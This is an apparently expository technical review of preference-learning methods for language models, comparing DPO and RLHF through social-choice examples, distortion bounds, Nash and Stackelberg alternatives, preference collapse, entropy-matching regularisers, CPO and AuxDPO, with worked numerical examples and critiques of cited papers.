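The dependence on the mix of responses persists with more data. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common types of user and three responses. The first type gives the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. DPO ranks it highest when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks the first response highest when that share rises to 4%.

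Comparisons also don't record how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. That slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the grant. They proved that in general no method can recover the average utility of each response from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. However, the learned order does match average utility if the differences between people act like independent noise with the same distribution for every response.

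The same problem can occur when preferences satisfy the triangle condition. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users want long summaries (reward 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), one third want short ones just as strongly, and one third slightly prefer medium ones (reward 1, against 0 for the others). Pooled, these users prefer a medium summary to either alternative 50.3% of the time and are evenly split between long and short. One set of scores fits these preferences exactly, so the triangle-curl is zero. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO's optimum produces medium summaries 36% of the time, more often than either other length. The policy that maximises average reward under the same KL penalty would produce them 2% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that some models may seem like a "safe average" partly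 because of the loss, and not only because of deliberate safety training.

The effect of pooling has been tested on real data. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both halves gets no label for which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one.

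| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row comes from a model that learns a distribution of scores for each response and ranks responses by the low end of that distribution, which penalises answers that score well on one standard and badly on the other. The experiment supports the claim that a single score mixes incompatible standards, but it doesn't show that the mixing follows a Borda count, since many kinds of averaging would give a figure between 3.7% and 52.4%.

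### Distortion

The examples above don't show how bad the outcome can get. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out the worst case in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assume that each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, choosing x over y with probability σ(k · [u(x) − u(y)]). Here k measures how reliably people choose what they like. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) With k at 5, a user whose utilities differ by the full 1 picks the better response 99.3% of the time.

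Distortion is the best average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 3 means training can lose two thirds of the achievable utility. When the KL divergence from the reference policy is limited, the comparison includes only policies within that limit. Gölz and colleagues treat DPO as equivalent to RLHF, assuming that the policy can express any distribution. Their bounds for large k are as follows.

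| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about k, at most of order k² | Can grow exponentially in k, or without bound |
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about k/2 | At least about k/2 |

An example shows why no method can avoid some distortion. Let k be 5, and suppose that 2.5% of users give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the rest give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.01. The first group chooses A almost every time, while the second slightly prefers the alternatives and chooses them only a little more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits 50 to 50. If each user provides only one anonymous comparison, a method has no way to distinguish A from the other responses, although A's average utility is about 2.5 times theirs.

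The exponential result for RLHF and DPO needs a more contrived set-up. Almost all comparisons involve a popular response C, which the reference policy hardly ever produces. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to C, leaving only A and B. A is somewhat useful to nearly everyone and B matters only to a tiny minority, but that minority's choices make B beat C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher score than A. The policy moves to B and loses nearly all of the achievable utility. The distortion is unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not independent draws.

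This construction depends on a large mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those that the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens to RLHF when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF can then produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one, and that a mismatch causes only moderate losses unless it is extreme. This weakens the case against RLHF more than the case against DPO, because RLHF projects often sample their pairs from the model in training, whereas DPO datasets often contain text from other models, as in the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes. Nobody has measured whether the mismatch in such datasets is close to extreme.

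### Nash and Stackelberg learning

One alternative is to stop using scores. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that reads two responses together and estimates the probability that a person prefers one to the other. It can represent cycles because it doesn't have to derive that probability from two separate scores. In place of the response with the highest score, Munos and colleagues look for the policy whose responses do best against the toughest opposing policy:

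maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

This is a two-player game in which each player picks a policy, and the solution is its Nash equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the 2/3 cycle, it produces A, B and C each a third of the time. In the colour example, it always answers blue, which beats both red and green 60% of the time. The distortion bound is good because the equilibrium policy also wins at least half its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility.

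Munos and colleagues argue that this outcome is also more stable. They describe three groups of people whose pooled preferences form a near-perfect cycle. A tiny change in the groups' sizes makes a score-maximising policy switch from always giving one response to always giving another, while the Nash solution barely changes. But the difference is this large only without a KL penalty. If one group is one percentage point smaller than a third of the population and the other two make up the difference, the best-fitting scores differ by at most 0.02. With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response equal probability, the KL-regularised optimum then gives the three responses probabilities of 37%, 33% and 30%.

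To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues propose the Nash-MD algorithm, which adds a KL penalty to the game. At each step, the current policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference policy, and responses that beat the blend become more likely. For an idealised policy that can set every probability freely, they prove that the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps.

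The method loses most of DPO's savings in compute and effort, because developers have to train a separate preference model, keep generating pairs of new responses, and run reinforcement learning on the results. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, the best version beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons, as judged by the language model PaLM 2. Munos and colleagues say that they did not intend the experiment to show that either method is better, since the methods relied on different learned models and the researchers did little tuning.

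A Nash policy must also answer at random when no response is preferred by a majority to each of the others. Pásztor and colleagues regard this as a drawback where consistency matters and propose a game with turns. One policy, the Leader, gives a response. A second, the Follower, sees it and tries to give one that people would prefer, so the Leader learns to give responses that are hard to improve on.

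Suppose the three groups in Condorcet's example make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the annotators. Every response loses to one of the others. Against its strongest rival, A gets 40% of the choices, B gets 35% and C gets 25%. Without a KL penalty, the Leader always answers A, because A does best against its strongest rival. The Follower replies to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A, so a user who keeps asking for another version sees every group's favourite within three answers. The Nash policy would instead choose among A, B and C at random, with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%.

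In experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the Follower's answers beat those of both RLHF and Nash learning, and the Leader did about as well as the Nash policy. The Follower starts from a draft, which may explain part of its advantage. Each Follower answer requires generating two responses, and training involves two policies that adapt to each other.

### Majorities and the limits of a single policy

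Defenders of RLHF point out that it works well despite these results. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that fitted scores can contradict the majority's ranking even when every pair has the same number of comparisons. Xiao and colleagues explain this gap between theory and practice by how developers collect labels. Most datasets have one label per pair, so each recorded preference is 0% or 100%. They proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks a response first if it beats all others in the recorded comparisons, and that the model reproduces the full order if the comparisons form one.

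When several annotators label each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing their labels with the majority's choice before training. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. In the colour example, blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so blue gets the highest score, as the majority would want.

This defence is limited because, with one label per pair, each "majority" is a single person. The theorem therefore guarantees agreement with the recorded labels, but not with the population's preferences. A neural network also generalises across similar responses, which again pools the judgements of different people. Majority labels create a further problem for DPO, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference get the same label.

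Respecting majorities may also be the wrong goal when a model can give different answers at different times. Xiao and colleagues propose that its answers should reflect each group's preferences fairly, and they show that RLHF fails to do so. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops a method to represent groups in proportion to their size, and shows that the method can't also follow the majority's ranking except in a limiting case. Developers therefore have to decide whether to prioritise proportional representation or the majority's ranking, whichever loss they train with.

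Some of the difficulty would remain under any method, because if half of the users want one answer and half want another, any single policy disappoints someone. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies impossibility theorems by Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen to RLHF. By Sen's theorem, a rule that accepts every possible set of preferences and respects unanimous ones can protect the individual rights of at most one person. But *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that the many differences between an election and a training run affect how such theorems carry over.

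Knowing who gave each label would help more than changing the loss. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy should aim for the highest average reward across types of user, which anonymous data can't reveal. If the same person labels a second pair alongside each comparison, developers can estimate how much people differ and partly correct DPO for it. If every type of user labels every pair, developers can find this policy with a suitable loss, but that loss can use only the pairs on which all types agree. To use the rest, developers would need a separate reward model for each type.

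In other cases the disagreement comes from missing information. The students in the Pell Grant example disagree because their families' incomes differ, and a chatbot could ask about income before it answers. The prompts for high-income and low-income students would then differ. DPO fits separate scores for each prompt, so a response would no longer need the same score for both groups.

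## The case that the KL-regularised optimum is the wrong target

If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and training reaches its target, whether the policy reflects people's preferences depends on assumption (b), that the KL-regularised optimum is the policy they want. Critics object that this optimum can almost erase a minority's preference and can favour the response most people like less.

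### A 60% majority

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the reward gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds by 1.5 to the power 1/β. The table gives the resulting probability of A.

| Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |
| A 1%, B 99% | 1.5% | 37% | 97% |

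With β at 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, as if ten independent observations had each favoured A by 1.5 to 1. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, the optimal policy almost never gives B, though 40% of people prefer it. If the reference policy favours B by 99 to 1, the optimal policy still gives B most of the time.

No single β reproduces the 60 to 40 split in both rows. The even reference policy needs a β of 1, while the lopsided one needs about 0.081. A training run normally uses one β for all its prompts, even though the reference odds differ from prompt to prompt.

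### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for cases in which the trained policy virtually disregards a minority's preferences. This can happen even with a perfect reward model. One cause is a small β, as in the first row of the table. The other is a reference policy that already gives nearly all the probability to one of two responses, because the optimum inherits that imbalance.

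Reference policies normally seem to assign very different probabilities to two responses to the same prompt. Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt in a dataset and found that one usually had nearly all of their combined probability under the reference policy, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each extra token halves the probability, a response that is ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely, a much larger gap than odds of 99 to 1.

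The values of β in common use are also small, typically 0.01 to 0.1 for RLHF and DPO according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). In the paper's example, a survey asks how to reduce income inequality, and 55% of people choose one policy while the rest split 20%, 15% and 10% among three others. With a uniform reference policy and β at 0.1, the KL-regularised optimum gives the leading answer more than 99.99% of the time. The effect extends to details nobody feels strongly about. When asked for short stories about a doctor and a relative, a DPO-trained model frequently reused the same name for the doctor.

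Both papers attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to maximising expected reward, an effect the KL penalty only counteracts. The 60% example supports this account when the reference policy is split evenly between A and B, because the policy always answers A without a penalty, and strengthening the penalty brings B back. When the reference policy is lopsided, a stronger penalty makes the policy lopsided too. The problem is that one coefficient controls both how spread out the policy is and how closely it follows the reference.

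### A regulariser that matches preferences

Xiao and colleagues asked what penalty would make the optimal policy reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly. The policy they wanted is

match(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), with the sum running over all responses y′.

In the example, it gives A 60% of the time whatever the reference policy. To find the penalty, they put an unknown function R of the policy's own probability into the objective and maximised

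Σ π(y) · [r(y) + R(π(y))],

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, a small increase in the probability of any response must change this sum at the same rate, so

r(y) + R(π) + π · R′(π) = constant.

If the maximum is the matching policy, then r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π · R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

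R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

Neither constant affects which policy is best, because C₁ adds the same amount to the objective for every policy, and so does C₂/π when averaged over the policy's responses. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out its responses are. Matching therefore requires maximising expected reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy. In the example, this objective is 0.896 for a policy that answers A 50% of the time, 0.916 at 60% and 0.405 at 100%.

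The KL penalty has this form only if β is 1 and the reference policy is uniform, and no useful language model is uniform. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias.

Without a reference policy, however, nothing keeps the model to readable text. Suppose one sensible reply scores 10 points higher than each of a million nonsensical strings. Under Bradley-Terry, annotators would prefer it to any one of them more than 99.99% of the time, yet the matching policy would produce it only about 2% of the time, because there are so many strings. The same problem appeared in training. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is token by token, reached 2,344 for the small model OPT-1.3B with the entropy objective, against about 7 with standard RLHF. Llama-2-7B came closer to standard RLHF, at 7.15 against 5.48, but one of its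 outputs repeated "thank" over and over.

Xiao and colleagues therefore proposed a conditional version, which uses the entropy term for responses whose reference probability is above a threshold and the ordinary KL term for the rest. The aim is to match preferences only among plausible responses. They trained both models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each pair of responses generated from new prompts, they measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's preference. The table shows the best threshold for each model at β = 1.

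| Model and method | Mismatch | Perplexity | Entropy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard RLHF | 2.23 | 4.82 | 1.05 | 108 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional matching | 1.57 | 5.64 | 0.79 | 254 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard RLHF | 1.17 | 6.64 | 1.84 | 89 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional matching | 0.89 | 6.78 | 1.57 | 241 |

The mismatch fell by 29% for Llama and 24% for OPT. (The paper's headline figure for OPT is 41%, from a run at β = 0.1. In these experiments β divides the learned reward, so the target in that run was a sharpened version of the reward model's preferences.) But entropy also fell, although the method was meant to preserve diversity, and responses more than doubled in length. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on responses that are already likely under the reference model. The thresholds were between 0.1 and 0.5, and hardly any complete response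 is that probable, so the training code presumably applied them to single tokens. If so, the theorem about matching whole responses doesn't directly cover the experiment. The mismatch was also measured against a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy matched human preferences.

Slocum and colleagues have a more flexible solution, which they call Soft Preference Learning. They split the KL penalty into two parts, an entropy bonus with weight α and a penalty with weight β for responses the reference policy considers unlikely. The optimal odds of A to B are then

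[ref(A)/ref(B)]^(β/α) · [P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A)]^(1/α).

Setting α equal to β gives back the usual optimum. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, A gets 60% under the even reference policy and 49% under the one that favours B by 99 to 1, so the reference still has some influence but no longer dominates. The method also has a DPO-style loss:

− average of log σ( α · log[π(chosen)/π(rejected)] − β · log[ref(chosen)/ref(rejected)] ).

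With α at 1 and β at 0, this is a DPO counterpart of Xiao and colleagues' regulariser, something they had left to future work. Slocum and colleagues got their best results with α between β and 1 rather than with full matching, and quality declined at high values of α. They trained Mistral-7B models and compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO sampled at a higher temperature, the usual way to get more varied text. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure.

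Changing the objective to a game doesn't make it easier to match a target policy. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generalises Nash learning by letting the payoff be any function of the pairwise preferences. It proves that no smooth, learnable payoff can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target policy, even when preferences follow Bradley-Terry. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) instead assumes an explicit relationship between preferences and a target language model, and derives training methods that learn this target directly.

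### Whether to match opinion or serve the majority

Better matching is an improvement only if people want a policy whose answers are as divided as their opinions. Suppose 60% of users always want A, the rest always want B, and the model can't distinguish the two groups. The table shows the share of users who see the answer they want after one response and after three independent responses.

| Policy | One response | Three responses |
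|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 60% |
| KL-regularised optimum, even reference (A 98%) | 60% | 62% |
| Matching (A 60%) | 52% | 88% |
| KL-regularised optimum, reference favours B (A 37%) | 47% | 83% |

The response most people prefer is the better choice when each user sees only one, but varied responses are better when users can ask again or a program picks the best of several attempts. Slocum and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, where trying different methods helps. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than DPO on hard grade-school problems with 128 attempts each.

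Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, offer a theoretical argument for the majority view. They ask which ways of scoring a model depend only on the preference data. They require that a better-liked response gets a higher score, and that a model's score is the average over the responses it produces. Only forms of win rate, the chance that the model's response beats a competitor's, meet these requirements. Under Bradley-Terry, always giving the highest-scoring response maximises the win rate against every competitor. But the averaging requirement already rules out any benefit from varying the responses, because an average can never exceed the score of the best single response. People who want a model to represent a range of views care about its responses taken together, which no average over individual responses can measure.

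Another reason to favour the majority is that disagreement can be error. Slocum and colleagues report 37% disagreement between annotators in the data they used, much of it thought to be random, and suggest that some sharpening removes noise much as a majority vote does. If 40% of annotators pick the wrong drug dose, a model should not recommend that dose 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues accept this and require the model to match the split in preferences only for prompts that depend on opinion and have no single correct answer. But a 60 to 40 split gives the same reward gap whether it comes from error or opinion, so developers need other information to tell the two apart.

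The case for matching is strongest when a model's answers influence many people. If a model gives the 55% answer on income inequality to practically everyone who asks, minority views disappear from a source that millions consult. In a commercial example from Xiao and colleagues, a restaurant chain is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and needs a different menu if its customers split 90 to 10 than if they split 20 to 80. However, random answers in the right proportions would serve the chain badly, because each answer would name only one dish. A response that states the split would be more useful, both to the chain and to someone who asks about inequality. Matching makes most sense where a response can't cover the alternatives, as with the names in a story.

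The lopsided KL-regularised optimum, which gives A 37% of the time, does worse than matching in both columns of the table and favours the less popular response. It is defensible only if the reference policy contains information that the preferences lack. That is plausible for grammar and factual knowledge, but much less so when the reference policy favours B only because it is shorter.

### Are DPO and RLHF equivalent only sometimes?

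Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, put this reversal at the centre of a different criticism. They argue that the derivation of DPO contains a hidden assumption, that the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The log-odds of the optimum are the reference log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β, so the assumption holds when

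log[ref(chosen)/ref(rejected)] > −[r(chosen) − r(rejected)] / β.

In the 60% example with the lopsided reference policy, the left side is log(1/99), or −4.60. The right side is −4.05 when β = 0.1, so the condition fails, but it is −8.11 when β = 0.05, so the condition holds. This matches the 37% and 97% in the first table. Yang and colleagues state as a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the condition holds for every pair in the dataset. Where it fails, they say, DPO only makes the chosen response more likely relative to the reference policy, without making it more likely than the rejected response.

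The 60% example contradicts the theorem. With unlimited labels, A is the chosen response in 60% of the pairs and B in 40%. Let m be the implicit reward of A minus that of B, which with the lopsided reference is

m = β · ( log[π(A)/π(B)] + 4.60 ).

As in the earlier example with an 80% majority, the average DPO loss is lowest where σ(m) equals the share of people who prefer A, which here gives m = log 1.5. With β at 0.1, the log-odds of A to B are then 4.05 − 4.60, or about −0.54, so A gets 37%. This is exactly the KL-regularised optimum, although the condition fails. The reference policy changes which probability of A corresponds to a given m, but it doesn't change the m that minimises the loss.

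The same calculation works for any reference policy that gives both responses nonzero probability. With more responses, it works for every pair if the policy is unrestricted and the data compare enough pairs. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) includes a theorem that standard DPO and standard RLHF have the same set of optimal solutions. Zhang and Ranganath also describe the two methods as having the same target.

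The proof is wrong because it counts each pair in one direction only. Yang and colleagues take the RLHF optimum, make the chosen response slightly more likely and show that the DPO loss falls. The loss does fall on the pairs that A won, but when the 40% that B won are included, raising A from 37% to 99% increases the average loss from 0.673 to 0.703. The one-sided argument would also rule out equivalence for the even reference policy, where the condition holds. If the labels are unanimous, the DPO loss has no finite minimum, whatever the reference policy. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation's algebra holds whether or not the condition does, and one of their proofs gives DPO's optimum the same log-odds as RLHF's.

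The fault lies in the target that DPO and RLHF share. Yang and colleagues recognise that RLHF also ends up ranking the rejected response higher in these cases, and call this the optimal trade-off for its objective. DPO makes the same trade-off at its population optimum.

They also argue that weak gradients trap DPO in an "undesirable" region, where the policy gives the chosen response a larger share of the pair's probability than the reference policy does, but still less than half. They say the gradient is small when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, and shrinks further during training. But the weight on each pair, σ(−β · M), starts at one half whatever the reference policy, because the margin M measures only the change from it.

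The weight does shrink later, but raising A from 1% to 50% brings M to 4.60 and, with β at 0.1, only lowers the weight to 0.39, which still gives a substantial gradient. The concern is more realistic for more extreme pairs. If the reference log-odds are −47, the weight has dropped to about 0.01 by the time the two responses are equally likely. This could explain part of why DPO seldom reverses the reference model's rankings in practice. But with labels in both directions, the net pull towards A is proportional to 0.6 − σ(β · M), which reaches zero at the KL-regularised optimum. In the example, the policy stops at 37% because that is the minimum of the loss, and a stronger gradient would only get it there sooner.

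### Constrained preference optimisation

Yang and colleagues found that their condition fails for 45.5% of preference pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 47, while the reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20. That average implies a typical reward gap of 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry means the chosen response is preferred only 50.5% of the time, so the scores were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. With a more realistic gap, where annotators prefer every chosen response 80% of the time, the condition would still fail for about a third of pairs if the reference log-odds were roughly normally distributed.

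Many of these failures may be harmless, because the condition compares two exact texts. For example, a policy might give a detailed answer 95% of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and the same curt answer the other 5%. Each detailed wording then has a probability of 0.095%, far below the curt answer's 5%. The policy fails the condition on every pair, although it nearly always gives the better kind of answer.

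Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for making chosen responses more likely than rejected ones. After an approximation, the loss for a pair becomes

−log σ( β · M − γ · [1/ref(chosen) + 1/ref(rejected)] ).

The extra term raises the target margin in training, most of all for responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. When γ is zero, the loss is the same as DPO's. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how large γ must be to make every chosen response more likely than the rejected one. For the 60% example, it gives about 0.0005. But the formula again assumes that all labels for a pair favour the same response. When 40% of the labels favour B, this γ raises A's probability only from 37% to 39%, and raising it above 50% requires a γ more than four times as large.

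A second version, E-CPOC, starts from a hard constraint that the chosen response must be more likely than the rejected one by a set margin. If two annotators disagree about a pair, no policy can satisfy both constraints. Yang and colleagues have so far developed this version only in theory.

They tested CPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against DPO and eight other methods. The scores below are win rates against a fixed competitor, as judged by a language model. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for length.

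| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO, which uses no reference policy | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% |

CPO came first on both benchmarks, but its lead on AlpacaEval 2 was small. The chosen γ of 0.25 scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 in a sensitivity test, so the result may be inflated.

CPO had a much larger advantage over DPO when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference policy. They fine-tuned it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. DPO scored between 15% and 17% on AlpacaEval 2, and CPO between 24% and 28%. DPO therefore depends heavily on a good reference policy, but these results don't show that it departs from RLHF, because the damage would also affect the KL-regularised optimum.

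CPO may also not work for the reason its theory gives. A 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the extra term, taken literally, would be around 10²⁹. Every pair would keep a weight of almost exactly 1 throughout training, and the loss would push chosen and rejected responses apart without limit. Unless the experiments rescaled these probabilities, for example by averaging over tokens, the gains come from this constant push rather than from a margin adapted to each pair.

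## The case that DPO misses the optimum because the model cannot express it

Even if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the KL-regularised optimum is the right target, DPO can miss that optimum, because its derivation also assumes that the policy can give any probability to any response (assumption (c)). A language model computes all its probabilities from one set of parameters, so making one response more likely changes the probabilities of others. This constraint can break the equivalence between DPO and RLHF even with unlimited data and perfect training.

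### DPO as a weighted projection

For restricted policies, Gopalan and colleagues proved a counterpart to Pukdee and colleagues' closest-fit result. They showed that DPO with unlimited labels finds the closest fit to the true reward among the implicit rewards that some setting of the model's parameters can produce, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. If the model can express the true reward, one setting of the parameters fits every pair and the comparison counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO fits the most frequently compared pairs at the expense of the rest.

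RLHF can avoid this trade-off because it learns the reward separately. If its reward model is accurate, reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy the language model can express.

### An example with three responses

In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, a prompt has three possible responses, with true rewards of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The policy has a single parameter t and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. It starts at t = 0, where each response has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 1. Raising A's probability relative to C's lowers B's relative to C's by the same factor, so the policy can't make both A and B more likely than C, even though both have higher true rewards.

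Up to a constant, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are βt, −βt and 0. Each pair therefore requires a different value of βt.

| Pair | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap | Value of βt that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1 | 2βt | −0.5 |
| A minus C | 1 | βt | 1 |
| B minus C | 2 | −βt | −2 |

If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, the loss is lowest near βt = 1. With β = 10, t = 0.1. The best response, B, loses probability, and the expected reward falls to 0.367 + 2 × 0.301, or about 0.97.

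If the dataset compares the three pairs equally often, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives σ(2βt) + σ(βt) = 0.694. The solution is βt = −0.43, so t moves the other way and B gains probability. The table compares these results, for β = 10, with RLHF using the true reward and the same restricted policy.

| Training | t | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.000 |
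| DPO, almost only A against C | 0.100 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 0.968 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.043 | 31.9% | 34.8% | 33.3% | 1.014 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 1.018 |

If the other two pairs are equally common, t changes sign when comparisons of A with C make up about 65% of the data. This happens even with unlimited labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly and a reference policy that covers all three responses. According to a summary of a talk by Gopalan (2025), *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, such failures are hard to anticipate because they depend on the preference data.

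The general theory relies on an approximation that is accurate only when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference. The example does not depend on this approximation. When β is 0.1 and almost all the comparisons are between A and C, t is about 10, and the policy gives A, the second-best response, more than 99.99% of the time. Its expected reward is about 1, whereas a policy with a large negative t would give B almost every time and have an expected reward of nearly 2.

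### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response. The offsets can represent the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. They must not absorb preferences that the policy could act on, so AuxDPO allows only offsets that would leave RLHF's solution unchanged. Near the reference policy, this means

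Σ ref(y) · δ(y) · ∇log π(y) = 0.

In the three-response example, the gradient of log π with respect to t is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so A and B must have the same offset. Setting both offsets to 1.5 and βt to −0.5 gives total rewards of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. Every comparison now fits exactly, and the counts no longer matter.

Gopalan and colleagues ran the example with two datasets, and their DPO results match β = 1. With 50 comparisons of A with C and 5 of each other pair, DPO ended at t = 0.40 with an expected reward of 0.895. With 10 comparisons of each pair, it ended at t = −0.43 with an expected reward of 1.17. AuxDPO ended at t = −0.50 with an expected reward of 1.20 on both datasets. AuxDPO therefore removes the dependence on counts, but the approximation is rough at β = 1. The KL-regularised objective is highest at about t = −1.0, where the expected reward is 1.42, so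 AuxDPO moves t only about half as far as it should.

They also fine-tuned three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often each model gave a better answer a higher score than a worse one, using a reward-model benchmark and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. In all twelve comparisons, AuxDPO improved on the starting model more than DPO did. The largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, also answered the exam questions directly.

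| Preference data used for training | Before | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, a general dataset | 25.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro questions | 25.4% | 46.6% | 52.0% |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects reported, including biology and law, while training with AuxDPO raised it in all ten.

The theory may not explain these gains. The UltraFeedback data contain about 340,000 pairs, or at most 680,000 responses, and the model has 8 billion parameters. The condition on the offsets is therefore 8 billion equations in at most 680,000 unknowns. In general, only offsets of zero satisfy them all, which would make AuxDPO the same as DPO. The implementation for large models instead penalises violations within each small batch and adds a term that rewards larger offsets, which keeps them from shrinking to zero. This implementation also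 used about 82 GB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GB for DPO.

Another experiment fits the theory better. When Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last layer or a small set of added parameters, which limits what the policy can express, AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO.

### When RLHF or DPO does better

RLHF has an advantage in the three-response example only because its reward model can express the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analyse the cases where the reward model, the policy or both are too restricted. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

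| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy, and DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum, and RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | Either can do better |

Their example of a restricted policy is in effect the one-parameter policy above, with rewards of 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. When each pair is compared equally often, the A–C and B–C comparisons push t in opposite directions and cancel, so DPO stays at t = 0 and produces C a third of the time for any β. With β at 0.1, RLHF moves t to about 10 or −10 and produces C less than 0.01% of the time.

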